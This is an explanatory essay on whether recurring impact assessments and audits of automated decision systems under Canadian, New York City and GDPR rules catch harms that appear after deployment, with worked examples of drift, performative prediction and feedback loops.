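# Do recurring impact assessments catch harms that emerge only after deployment?

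## What recurring impact assessments are, and what counts as catching a harm

A recurring impact assessment is a structured examination of the harm that an automated decision system may do, which an organisation carries out before launch and repeats while the system is in use. The European Union's data protection law of 2016, a Canadian federal directive of 2019 and a New York City hiring law of 2021 all require some form of assessment before a system is used on real cases and some form of review afterwards. The later review matters most for emergent harms, which are absent or invisible at launch and arise from the system's use in its setting. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the guidance that federal departments follow, explains that risks are "difficult to fully anticipate during the development of a system".

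### What an assessment asks and produces

An automated decision system is software that makes, or materially helps to make, a decision about a person, such as whether to grant a visa, pay a benefit or offer a job interview. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* defines these systems to include any technology that assists or replaces human judgment, so both hand-written rules and machine learning can qualify. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists everyday examples, including estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, screening résumés for interviews, and summarising a client's file for an officer. The summary counts even though the officer makes the decision. A spam filter does not count, and neither does a program that rejects applicants under 18 because a regulation sets that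 minimum age, since applying the regulation requires no judgment.

In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out what a system is for, whom it could hurt and how the organisation will address those harms. Article 35 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR, sets the minimum content of a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The organisation must describe the processing and its purposes, assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people's rights and freedoms, and list the measures to address those risks.

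In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a standard form for data protection impact assessments and opened it to public comment until June. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) ends with a decision to abandon the processing, consult the regulator, approve, or approve on conditions. Under its companion *Explainer* (2026), organisations must record accidents and attacks, as well as the risks that remain when everything works as designed and everybody follows the rules. Harms of that sort don't trigger an error message, so an assessor has to look for them.

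In Canada's assessment, a department answers 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. If it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off its risk score. The final risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system at one of four impact levels, from Level I (little or no impact) to Level IV (very high impact), and the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a model that helps manage the employment insurance workload scored 30 points for risk and 29 for mitigation. That made it a Level I system, which needs no peer review and no notice to the people affected.

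The instructions require a department to select the lowest-scoring option when it does not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department earns no credit, but for risk questions it means that whatever the department does not yet know about its system counts as low risk until somebody revises the form.

### Three ways of looking again

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, treats an assessment's conclusion as temporary. Each authorisation has an expiry date and a list of conditions that would invalidate it sooner. Organisations have three ways to check whether a conclusion still holds.

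A *scheduled review* is due at a fixed interval, such as when an employer commissions a new audit of its résumé screener every year, whether or not anything seems wrong. A *change-triggered review* is due when the system, its use or its risk changes. For example, a visa office reassesses its triage tool because it wants to extend the tool from tourists to students. *Continuous monitoring* means measuring a system's behaviour or effects as it runs. For example, a benefits agency counts refusals by region every day and alerts an official when one region's rate jumps.

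A scheduled review takes place even if nobody suspects a harm, but it may come long after the harm begins. If audits are yearly and a harm begins at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average and twelve at most.

Change-triggered review can be much quicker, provided that somebody recognises the change. The Government of Canada tells departments to complete a new assessment when they upgrade a system's analytical capabilities, apply it to a different group of clients or use it for another service. Routine maintenance, security patches and retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions do not require one. These triggers all depend on something the department does, so no review is prompted if the applicants change while the software stays the same, which is one form of drift. WP29, the group of European regulators that preceded the EDPB, took a broader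 view in 2017, advising that a change in society can also raise the risk, for example when new categories of people become vulnerable to discrimination. The advice is sensible, but an organisation may need something like a review to notice such a change.

Continuous monitoring is the fastest of the three and the narrowest, because it covers only quantities chosen in advance. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends resetting alarm thresholds on a regular schedule and after major changes, and adding reports from users and outside researchers to catch what automated monitors miss. *R-BED* includes a separate scheduled challenge, in which testers independently retest the safeguards and the monitors themselves. Both recommendations imply that a monitor, like the system it tracks, can become outdated.

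### What Canada, New York and the GDPR repeat

Canada's recurring assessment is a questionnaire that a department fills in about itself at the start of the design phase and again before launch. The department publishes the result and must then review, approve and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. The department chooses the interval, but the Government of Canada suggests more frequent reviews for systems with high volumes, fast-changing surroundings or an impact level of III or IV.

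New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has completed a bias audit of it within the past year. This audit is the only one of the three assessments that expires. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the most selected group. The *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), gives an example in which a tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%), an impact ratio of 0.84. Once there is enough data from real use of the tool, the audit must use that data, so a second audit can in principle show something that the first could not.

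The GDPR sets no interval for reviews, but organisations must carry one out "where necessary", and at least when the risk changes. The duty is narrow because Article 35(11) frames the review as a check on whether the processing is performed in accordance with the assessment. An organisation could truthfully report that it is, even while its system did harm not foreseen in the assessment. WP29 took a more demanding view and called the DPIA "a continual process, not a one-time exercise", though it presented regular reassessment as good practice.

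| | Canada: Algorithmic Impact Assessment | New York City: bias audit | GDPR: DPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessor | The federal department that uses the system | An independent auditor | The organisation responsible for the processing, with advice from its data protection officer |
| Timing | At design and before launch; then on a schedule and when functionality or scope changes | Before first use; then every year | Before high-risk processing; then at least when the risk changes |
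| Measure | Scored answers to 106 questions | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | Necessity, proportionality and risk; no fixed metric |
| Publication | Final results, on a government website | Date and summary of the latest audit | Voluntary |
| Enforcer | Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | National data protection authorities |

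In New York, the audited organisation hires its auditor, which limits the auditor's independence. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) classes New York's auditors as external, as distinct from internal auditors, who belong to the organisation, and third parties such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. The paper also compares penalties. A GDPR fine can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and twice that for severe violations. New York's penalties run up to $1,500 per instance, and in Canada the Treasury Board decides case by case.

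### The test for catching a harm

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), which concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models, describes assessment after release as comparing real-world outcomes with the earlier risk analysis and looking for new risks. That is a fair account of the aim for any automated system. Whether a reassessment achieves it is a stricter matter. It catches a harm only if four things happen before outsiders report the harm:

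1. The reassessment takes place.
2. The assessors measure something that the harm would alter.
3. Somebody reads the result and notices the harm.
4. The finding leads to a change in the system or its use, or to its withdrawal.

Suppose a résumé screener starts marking down people with career gaps some months after launch, and this falls hardest on applicants who have been ill. The employer commissions its yearly independent audit on time, and the calculations are correct. But *Null Compliance* (2024) points out that New York's audits measure only disparate impact by race and gender. If illness is about equally common across those groups, the impact ratios barely change and the harm continues.

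If the harm does fall on one racial group and the ratio drops, an employer could still publish the figure without anyone there asking why. Even if someone does ask, Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results", according to the DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), although other laws against discrimination still apply. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which discusses far larger dangers, makes the general point that detection may leave a hazard in place unless the warning reaches someone with the authority to intervene.

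The test is demanding in some respects. It doesn't count a harm as caught if a department reopens its assessment only after a newspaper reports the harm, or if a reviewer records the harm as an acceptable risk and approves the system unchanged. It also doesn't count deterrence. Some developers may well build more carefully because they know an auditor will come, but that is little evidence that the assessment finds harms that have already occurred.

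Because all four conditions must hold, moderate weaknesses compound. If each condition holds 70% of the time, independently of the others, assessments catch about 24% of harms (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If one of the four always held, the share would rise only to about 34%. To catch half of all harms, each condition would have to hold about 84% of the time.

The 70% figure is illustrative, and independence is a strong assumption, because organisations that assess on time are probably also the ones that read the results. If half of all organisations are careful and meet each condition 95% of the time, while the other half are careless and meet each 45% of the time, the average is still 70% but the overall catch rate rises to 43%. The careful half catch 81% of their harms and the careless half catch 4%, so the assessments do little to protect people whose applications the careless half handle.

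If each yearly round had an independent 24% chance of catching a lasting harm, three rounds would catch 56% of such harms and ten would catch 94%. But assessors usually repeat the same questions. Suppose their measures can never register 30% of harms, and whether the remaining three conditions are met is independent from year to year. Ten rounds would then catch 69% of harms, and no number of further rounds would catch more than 70%. Repetition can make up for a missed deadline or an inattentive reader, but not for a measure that the harm doesn't affect, so the content of a reassessment matters at least as much as its frequency.

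### Why the catch rate is hard to establish

Real numbers for this calculation are hard to get, mainly because successful catches leave little public trace. An organisation that finds a fault in its own system and quietly repairs it has fully met the test, but it has few reasons to announce the repair. The GDPR does not require anyone to publish a DPIA, as the German site datenschutz notizen notes, and the EDPB says only that publication may be good practice. The EDPB's template includes a version log, which would show how an assessment changed over time, but the organisation decides whether anyone outside sees it.

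Old assessments also disappear. New York employers need to post a summary of only the most recent audit, and the DCWP rule lets them take it down six months after they last use the tool. A researcher who wants to compare impact ratios from one year to the next must have saved the earlier page. It can even be unclear whether a required reassessment took place. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller found inaccurate compliance reviews when auditing the city's enforcement.

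Publicly known cases therefore over-represent harms that internal reviewers missed, because journalists, courts and regulators publish what they find. So a shortage of published catches is only weak evidence that catches are rare. Even when a department changes its system shortly after a review, it may have been responding to a complaint or a budget cut rather than to the review. Harms that nobody noticed appear in no record, so the total number of harms, which any catch rate needs as its denominator, is unknown.

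## Four views on when and how harm is best found

Researchers and officials disagree about how best to find the harms of automated decision systems. Some would put most of the effort into assessment before launch, some into scheduled reviews, and some into monitoring and reports from the people affected. Others think timing matters much less than whether a regulator or a court will act on the result. Few hold only one of these views, and a single article often contains arguments for two or three of them.

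### Assess before launch

The argument for early assessment usually starts from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. While a technology is young, people can change it cheaply but don't yet know what harm it will do. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him on this point: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people know the harm, businesses and governments depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

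Before a benefits agency launches a model that scores claims for fraud, an analyst might need only a day to remove a doubtful variable. Two years later, the agency may have let go the staff who checked claims by hand, signed a maintenance contract, and refused thousands of claims partly because of the scores. A reviewer who finds the variable then will meet far more resistance, because fixing the flaw would take much more work and admitting it may mean reopening those claims.

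The law professor Andrew Selbst (2021) applies this reasoning to software in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. He writes that one goal of an assessment is to make the people who build a system think methodically about its effects while they are still designing it, "heading off risks before they become too costly to correct". He compares bias to technical debt, programmers' term for a shortcut that saves work now but creates more later. Bias is easier to remove from a new product than from one that has run for years alongside other models, because by then the bias may be reinforcing itself.

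His other goal is to record what the designers decided and why. Many choices interact in a complex system, so someone investigating a failure years later will struggle to work out which ones caused it unless the designers wrote down their reasons at the time. This seems to be the better argument for emergent harms, because an assessment that missed a harm can still help investigators find its cause sooner.

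Early assessment also lets opponents object while a project can still be stopped. Selbst's model is the US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires an agency to compare the reasonable alternatives to a project, publish a draft assessment, take public comments and answer them in the final version. Opponents therefore have a document to respond to and a deadline for objecting. Data & Society, a New York research institute, studied an assessment with a city government. Its report, *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, goes further than Selbst and treats a slower project timeline as a goal, because it gives officials time to reflect and negotiate changes. The city's staff told the institute that an earlier or more public assessment could have addressed some of the concerns that later appeared in a newspaper.

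One half of Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for early assessment. If nobody can foresee the need for change while change is easy, an early assessment will miss the harms that emerge in use. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with what Collingridge concluded from it. He recommended that people keep searching for errors, prefer technologies that are easy to correct, keep alternatives available, and choose designs whose performance suffers little when something goes wrong, rather than try to improve prediction.

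For the benefits agency, that advice would mean keeping some staff who can still check claims by hand and writing an exit clause into the contract, so that the agency can still make changes if it finds harm in year three. Collingridge therefore supports work before launch, but much of that work is preparation for harms discovered later.

### Reassess at intervals

Before launch, an organisation can test its system only on past cases, volunteers or invented examples. The people it is later used on may differ from these, and some will change their behaviour because the system exists. *Social Control of Technological Risks* makes the general point that a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. If that is right, assessors who look again after a year of real use will have evidence that they could not have had before launch,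 however careful they were.

The Government of Canada's guidance gives another reason to repeat assessments. A department can change a system's impact level only by completing a new assessment with updated information. Until it does, the safeguards are still based on what the department knew before launch.

Suppose a department scores 80 of the 169 risk points at launch and earns no reduction for mitigation. That is 47%, which makes the system Level II. During the first year, officials learn that the effects of its decisions last longer and are harder to reverse than they had assumed. Redoing the form with corrected answers would add seven points, raising the score to 51% and moving the system to Level III. Until somebody does this, the people affected don't get the protections required at that level. According to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a consultation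 paper by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies of the Treasury Board's policy staff, a human must make the final decision at Level III and the department must have a contingency plan.

A due date also makes organisations look for faults. Most have little reason to do so when a system appears to work, and some have reasons not to. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who work under New York City's hiring law. One described clients who collected no data on ethnicity or gender, because such data are sensitive, and concluded that their tools could not be biased. Another said that some clients shared little data until the first results showed a problem, and then shared everything. It is doubtful that either kind of client would have commissioned an audit without a legal deadline.

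Groves and colleagues judge that the law has failed to create an effective audit regime, but they would strengthen the audits and not abolish them. They want similar laws to:

- place duties on the vendors that build hiring tools, since the employer often lacks the data an auditor needs;
- give a regulator a central repository for the audits;
- define who counts as an independent auditor, and oversee auditors' work;
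- guarantee certified auditors access to data.

The repository would help applicants compare employers, and it would presumably also keep last year's audit so that it could be compared with this year's. Duties on vendors matter because a fault in a widely used tool may look like noise in one employer's records but be clear in the records of fifty.

Canada's experience suggests that more frequent reviews are not always better. The directive was originally due for review every six months, and Bitar and colleagues reported that this schedule caused policy and operational difficulties. They proposed a review every two years, with a power for the government's Chief Information Officer to call extra ones. These were reviews of a policy rather than a system, but the trade-off is similar. Very short intervals take up the time of the people who would have to act on the findings, while long ones leave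 a harm unaddressed for most of the time it lasts.

### Monitor continuously and collect reports from those affected

Two arguments support continuous monitoring and reports from the public. The simpler one is that a wrongful refusal hurts somebody immediately, whenever the next review is due. The other is that assessors look for the risks they already have in mind, and they will tend to have the same risks in mind next year.

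Although Selbst favours assessment before launch, he criticises Canada's questionnaire on this point. In the version he examined, a health service and a licensing office had to answer the same questions, including whether a system would use personal information and whether its data came from several sources. A "yes" to either of these is little help in judging whether the system will discriminate. He would have designers describe each data source, explain why they chose it and say what effects they expect, because open questions can reveal problems that the form's author never considered.

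His most vivid example is a satirical paper by Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin. They imagine an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food, and apply the usual audit frameworks to show that it is fair, accountable and transparent. An audit that checks only whether the selection is biased would not cover the harm of killing the people selected.

Open questions are of limited help because the same designers answer them. In *The Watchtower Imperative*, Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue that the testers inside AI companies are mostly adult technical professionals, who test for the failures they can imagine. A prompt that a security researcher recognises as manipulation may seem like friendly conversation to a child. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, also build up over months, so testing single answers before release would not reveal them.

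In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) propose letting anyone who deals with a system report an experience that seems harmful. An administrator pools the reports over time and acts when a pattern appears. In one of their examples, clinicians report mistakes made by an AI tool that writes up medical appointments, and the reports might show that the tool tends to go wrong when a patient must take a medicine on a schedule. A doctor who corrects the notes every day would notice this quickly, but a general questionnaire probably wouldn't ask about it.

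Dai and colleagues also argue on political grounds that the consent of the governed is an ongoing process, so people need a way to withdraw it while a system is in use. Most proposals for "democratic" AI instead invite the public to help set a system's rules before release. On this view, a reporting channel is valuable apart from the faults it finds, because it gives standing to people who are only data in a yearly audit.

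Dai and colleagues acknowledge the proposal's weaknesses. Reports come only from people who know that the channel exists and think reporting is worth the trouble. Some reporters will try to game the channel. An administrator inside the company can see the system's full history and change the system directly, but can also ignore or hide what the reports show. An outside group can bring public or legal pressure but cannot alter the system, and often runs out of money.

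Reports are also limited in hiring and benefits because people often can't tell that they have been harmed. A doctor can see that a note is wrong, but a job applicant rejected by a résumé screener usually gets only a short email or no reply. She can't tell whether an equally qualified man got an interview. Dai and colleagues note that participants in earlier research were often unsure whether to call an algorithm's behaviour harmful when they didn't know how it had treated others. Reports and monitoring of outcomes by group are often treated as one approach because both are fast, but reports are likely to work best where each victim can recognise the harm, and monitoring where the harm shows only in the totals.

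### Enforce, or expect paperwork

All three approaches assume that an organisation that learns of a harm will act on it. Critics of impact assessment think the approaches depend on this assumption more than on any other, and that it has the least support.

Groves and colleagues stress that New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio. Its sponsors seem to have expected publicity to be enough, because applicants would read the audits, employers would worry about their reputations, and vendors would improve their products. But each employer decides for itself whether its tool falls under the law, and applicants cannot formally challenge that decision. If a company's website shows no audit, an outsider cannot tell whether the company uses no such tool, uses one it considers exempt, or is breaking the law. Groves and colleagues urge policymakers not to avoid enforcement, which they call "a primary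 driver of compliance".

The chance of a penalty matters as much as its size. Groves and colleagues put the fine at $500 to $1,500 for each day of violation, so a full year at the top rate comes to $547,500. An employer that sees a 1% chance of paying that amount faces an expected cost of about $5,500. At a 10% chance, the expected cost is about $55,000. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that cares only about money will skip it when the chance is 1% and buy it when the chance is 10%.

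Even an assessment done on schedule can miss harms if the organisation controls what it measures. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that assessors and institutions construct "impacts" together. A harm is what happens to a person, such as four months without work, while an impact is what assessors and institutions agree to count in its place, such as an impact ratio of 0.84. This substitution is unavoidable because no form can record everyone's experience, but organisations will tend to choose impacts that are easy to measure and manage. If the people harmed have no say in that choice, the assessment's figures can be accurate but poorly reflect what happens to them.

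Another law professor, Ari Waldman, argues in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2019) that companies meet privacy law with symbolic compliance: policies, training courses and assessments that look like legal protection but provide little of it. The danger increases when regulators and courts accept these symbols as proof that a company has obeyed the law. Selbst cites Waldman among the scholars who think that only audits modeled on those in securities law can restrain companies.

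Selbst accepts part of this criticism. He expects assessments to improve design only in organisations "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance". He still thinks a legal duty to assess is worth having, because regulators would learn enough from the documents to write better rules later, even if some companies didn't take part in good faith. He also doesn't think accountability always requires publicity. Companies may cooperate more readily with a regulator when they don't have to publish the assessment, as under the GDPR, but secrecy also makes it easier for them to influence the regulator in their favour.

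The same problem arises in a milder form with public bodies. Bitar and colleagues write that Canadian departments and officials who ignore the directive can face consequences ranging from extra training to financial penalties, but that the Treasury Board Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action under it. That could mean either that departments complied or that nobody enforced the directive.

Enforcement can discourage companies from measuring harm, a drawback its advocates sometimes overlook. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that a published audit could support a lawsuit. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise measuring as little as the law allows. Selbst lists the wish to avoid liability among the forces that weaken early assessment. The problem would shrink if the law punished companies more heavily for failing to look for harm than for honestly finding it, but some companies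 would then get off lightly for harms they caused. Strict enforcement also cannot make an audit detect harms that it doesn't measure.

### Which views are compatible

Most of the disagreement is about emphasis. Enforcement mainly affects two of the four conditions for catching a harm, whether the reassessment takes place and whether a change follows. Monitoring and public reports widen what an organisation can see. A due date makes somebody look at the result, and work before launch makes changes easier to carry out. An organisation could do all of this, and many of the writers say it should. Dai and colleagues present reporting as a complement to other evaluations, and Groves and colleagues suggest impact assessments as a supplement to audits.

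Canada's directive already mixes the approaches. Besides the assessments, the Government of Canada in 2021 told departments to monitor outcomes "on a scheduled basis" so as "to safeguard against unintentional outcomes", but Bitar and colleagues describe this duty as continuous.

Three conflicts remain even when everybody agrees to combine the methods. One is over how much an organisation must show before launch. People who trust monitoring may be willing to release a system with open questions if the organisation promises to monitor it. Advocates of early assessment object that such a promise lets a doubtful project get past the last point at which it is easy to refuse. Collingridge's advice suggests a compromise, which is to accept the promise only if the organisation can actually switch the system off.

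A fixed yearly audit can track change because it measures the same things in the same way each time, but it is poor at finding harms that nobody expected, since that requires asking new questions. An open-ended review has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Organisations could keep a fixed core and add open questions around it, but the core is easier to enforce, so it will tend to get most of the attention.

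The last conflict is between liability and candour. Reviews find more when staff can speak freely, but a full written record, which helps courts and regulators act, can make staff less candid.

### The cruxes

A clear answer to any of five factual questions should change how much weight a reasonable person gives each of the four views.

1. Can a periodic check see the harm at all? If emergent harms usually alter something that assessors measure, the interval between reviews is worth arguing about. If they usually don't, a shorter interval achieves nothing, and the case for public reports and open questions becomes much stronger.

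2. Do organisations carry out the reassessments? A rule that departments or employers ignore gives no evidence about whether reassessment works. Widespread neglect would support the enforcement view, and it would also mean that better questionnaires are not the most urgent need. If organisations do reassess on time without much threat of punishment, the charge of paperwork has to rest on what the reviews contain.

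3. Do repeated measurements show change? A yearly figure is useful only if it moves when the system's behaviour moves and stays fairly still otherwise. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the city's guidance hardly mentions sampling, and that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that gave excellent results. If figures rise and fall mainly with the choice of data, two audits in a row may say less about a tool than one careful study.

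4. Do change triggers fire? Reviews that wait for a change in risk cost less than reviews every year, and they come at the right moment if the organisation notices the change and admits that it matters. If triggers fire reliably, fixed dates are largely redundant. If they seldom fire, a fixed date is needed as a backstop, however crude it looks.

5. Who finds harms first? Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability, from the Ground Up* credits investigative journalists and critical scholars with making the harms of these systems more visible, and contrasts this with Canada's reliance on departments to vouch for their own systems. If outsiders usually come first even where reviews take place on time, money spent on another round of internal assessment might do more good in a complaints office or in access for researchers. Published cases can't settle this alone, but a case in which an organisation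 reviewed its system and missed a harm that outsiders then found is strong evidence about that kind of review.

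## How harm arises after a system has passed, and what a yearly check can see

Even an on-time review with honest data and attentive readers may be unable to detect an emergent harm, depending on how the harm arises. A system can become harmful without any change to its code when different people start to apply, the same facts about a person come to mean something else, staff find a new use for it, or its own decisions alter the data.

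### Drift and changes of use

Let X stand for what a system knows about a person and Y for the outcome it predicts, such as whether a benefit claim is fraudulent. The share of people with each combination of the two is

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X)

P(X) describes who applies, and P(Y | X) is the chance of the outcome for somebody with those features. Developers fit a model to data from one such distribution and test it on more data from the same one. Drift is a change in either P(X) or P(Y | X).

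A change in inputs alters P(X). If e(x) is the model's error rate for people of type x, its overall error rate is the sum of P(x) × e(x) over all types. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 5% of employees and 20% of the self-employed, whose income is irregular. If 10% of claimants are self-employed, the model wrongly flags 6.5% of all claimants. If a recession raises that share to 40%, it wrongly flags 11%, even though its error rate for each group is unchanged. A reviewer could predict this increase by counting the claimants in each group, without waiting to learn which claims were fraudulent.

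The data about people may also change while the people stay the same. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* gives the example of laboratory values shifting because a hospital buys new instruments. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody altered the models. The decline in the models' risk estimates was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics. This is only an association, based on four systems from one organisation, but it suggests that a reviewer who checks only whether the patients have changed may miss the source of the decline.

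A model can become inaccurate when the relation between inputs and outcomes, P(Y | X), changes. Suppose 10% of claimants who report a lodger are breaking the rules on household income. Parliament then exempts most rent from lodgers, and the share falls to 2%. The same people apply with the same features, so the model's estimate of their risk stays at 10%, five times the true figure. Monitoring the inputs would not reveal the error. To find it, a reviewer needs recent outcomes, or has to know about the new law and recognise that it affects the model's accuracy.

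*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile phone company. The model met its targets for up to five months and then fell below them. Precision, the share of flagged customers who left, dropped sharply. The company tracked shifts in the inputs and missing values as warning indicators, but neither explained the drop.

When a system's use changes, P(X) and P(Y | X) can both stay constant among the original applicants. The system may be used on a new population, with its own P(X) and P(Y | X), on which nobody has tested it, or its score may be used for a different decision. A model that wrongly flags 6% of claimants does modest harm if a flag leads to a phone call, but much more if it stops the payment. The error rate is the same in both cases, so an audit of error rates would miss the difference.

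The way people use a system can change without anyone deciding to change it. Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, point out in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) that people who use general-purpose models for health questions keep adapting their prompts and expectations as they gain experience. They doubt that complaints alone would reveal the resulting problems. Clinicians also adapt, accepting fewer alerts as the alerts repeat, according to *From model failure to system harm*. The sam​e paper notes that a triage tool can spare doctors some alerts while moving the work to someone else. A model's accuracy could stay the same through all of these changes.

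### Predictions that change what they predict

In the cases so far, the world changes for its own reasons. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the mathematics of cases in which the model causes the change. They write D(θ) for the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's real cost, which they call its performative risk, is its average loss on the distribution that it brings about:

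PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Z is a person's features and outcome together, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction. A test before launch uses older data, so it measures something else.

One of their examples is a bank that charges more interest to borrowers it thinks risky, which makes those borrowers more likely to default. To illustrate with numbers adapted from another of their examples, suppose the bank has two equally large groups of borrowers. If everyone paid the same interest, 26% of the riskier group and 14% of the safer group would default, which is 6 points above and below the average of 20%. But the bank sets interest by predicted risk, and for every point that a group's predicted default rate is above or below 20%, its actual rate moves a quarter of a point in the same direction. If the model predicts rates θ points above and below 20%, the actual rates will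 be 6 + θ/4 points above and below it.

The first model, trained on old data, predicts that 26% of the riskier group will default. After launch, 27.5% do. A reviewer notices the 1.5-point gap, and the bank retrains the model on the new data. The next model predicts 27.5%, and just under 27.9% default, so the gap is now less than 0.4 points. Retraining settles at a distance of 6/(1 − 1/4) = 8 points, where the model predicts 28% and 28% default. The gap between prediction and outcome shrinks with each review, while the riskier borrowers end up slightly worse off than they were after launch. The pricing causes two of every 28 defaults in that group, and comparing predictions with outcomes can't reveal them.

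Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable when it is the best fit to the data it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, compare such points to echo chambers, because the incoming data never contradict the model. They also give a condition, ε < γ/β, under which retraining is sure to converge to a single stable point. Here ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move, γ how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β how strongly the loss's slope responds to the data. When feedback is weak, retraining therefore tends to settle on a model that the incoming data don't contradict.

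A stable system isn't necessarily a good one. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) contains an example in which retraining converges to the model with the highest performative risk. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, explain why nobody would notice. A reviewer can check that a model is stable using only the data it has produced, but checking that it is the best available requires knowing how people would have responded to every other model.

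Even the model with the lowest performative risk may be bad for borrowers. In the bank example, its distance is 6/(1 − 2 × 1/4) = 12 points. It predicts that 32% of the riskier group will default, but 29% do. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.1528 against 0.1536), because pushing the groups' default rates apart makes individual outcomes easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. A reviewer who judged the bank on squared error alone would prefer this model, even though more of the riskier borrowers default under it.

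van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a medical case with higher stakes. A hospital wants to spare dying cancer patients needless radiotherapy, so it treats only those whom a model expects to live longer. These are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the people it helps most.

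Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones, and that under the old policy of treating everyone, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survived six months. Without treatment, survival in the fast-growing group falls to 25%. The model's AUROC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The drop in survival raises the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.68, so an annual report would record an improvement.

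A calibration check, which compares predicted with actual risk, would detect a change here, since the model predicted that 40% of patients would survive and 25% did. But it wouldn't show whether the change was good. Kehrenberg and colleagues mention US school districts that predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. When the help works, the predictions turn out wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, for policies of this kind, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it guides treatment has made no difference to outcomes. To tell whether a model did harm, as in the hospital, or helped, as in the school districts, a reviewer needs to know what would have happened without it, for example from a trial in which some decisions are made without the model.

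### A feedback loop in two districts

A feedback loop can also form when a system's decisions determine which facts people record. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models a police force that sends an officer each day to one of two districts, A or B, based on past crime records. It represents those records as an urn of red balls for A and black balls for B.

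1. The force draws a ball at random, sends the officer to the district of that colour, and puts the ball back.
2. The officer discovers a crime with probability λ, which is the same in both districts.
3. If the officer discovers one, the force adds another ball of that colour.
4. Nobody patrols the other district that day, so it produces no record.

Suppose the urn starts with six red balls and four black ones, perhaps because of where officers happened to patrol in earlier years. The next record comes from A with probability 6/10. The expected share of red balls after that record is (6 + 0.6)/11, which is again 60%. It stays at 60% after every later record rather than moving towards the true 50%.

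The outcome in any one city depends on luck. Ensign and colleagues show that the long-run share is a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. With starting counts of six and four, the distribution has a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of about 15 points. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split between the districts is equally likely. Early draws matter most, because a new ball moves the share much more when the urn holds ten balls than when it holds a thousand.

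Suppose the share of patrols sent to A has settled at 70% when a reviewer carries out the yearly check. During the year the force made 1,000 patrols, 700 in A and 300 in B, and in both places one patrol in ten found a crime. The records show 70 crimes in A and 30 in B, which matches the system's forecast that 70% of recorded crime would be in A. The system passes the check, and will pass next year for the same reason, even though residents of A face more than twice as many patrols as equally law-abiding residents of B.

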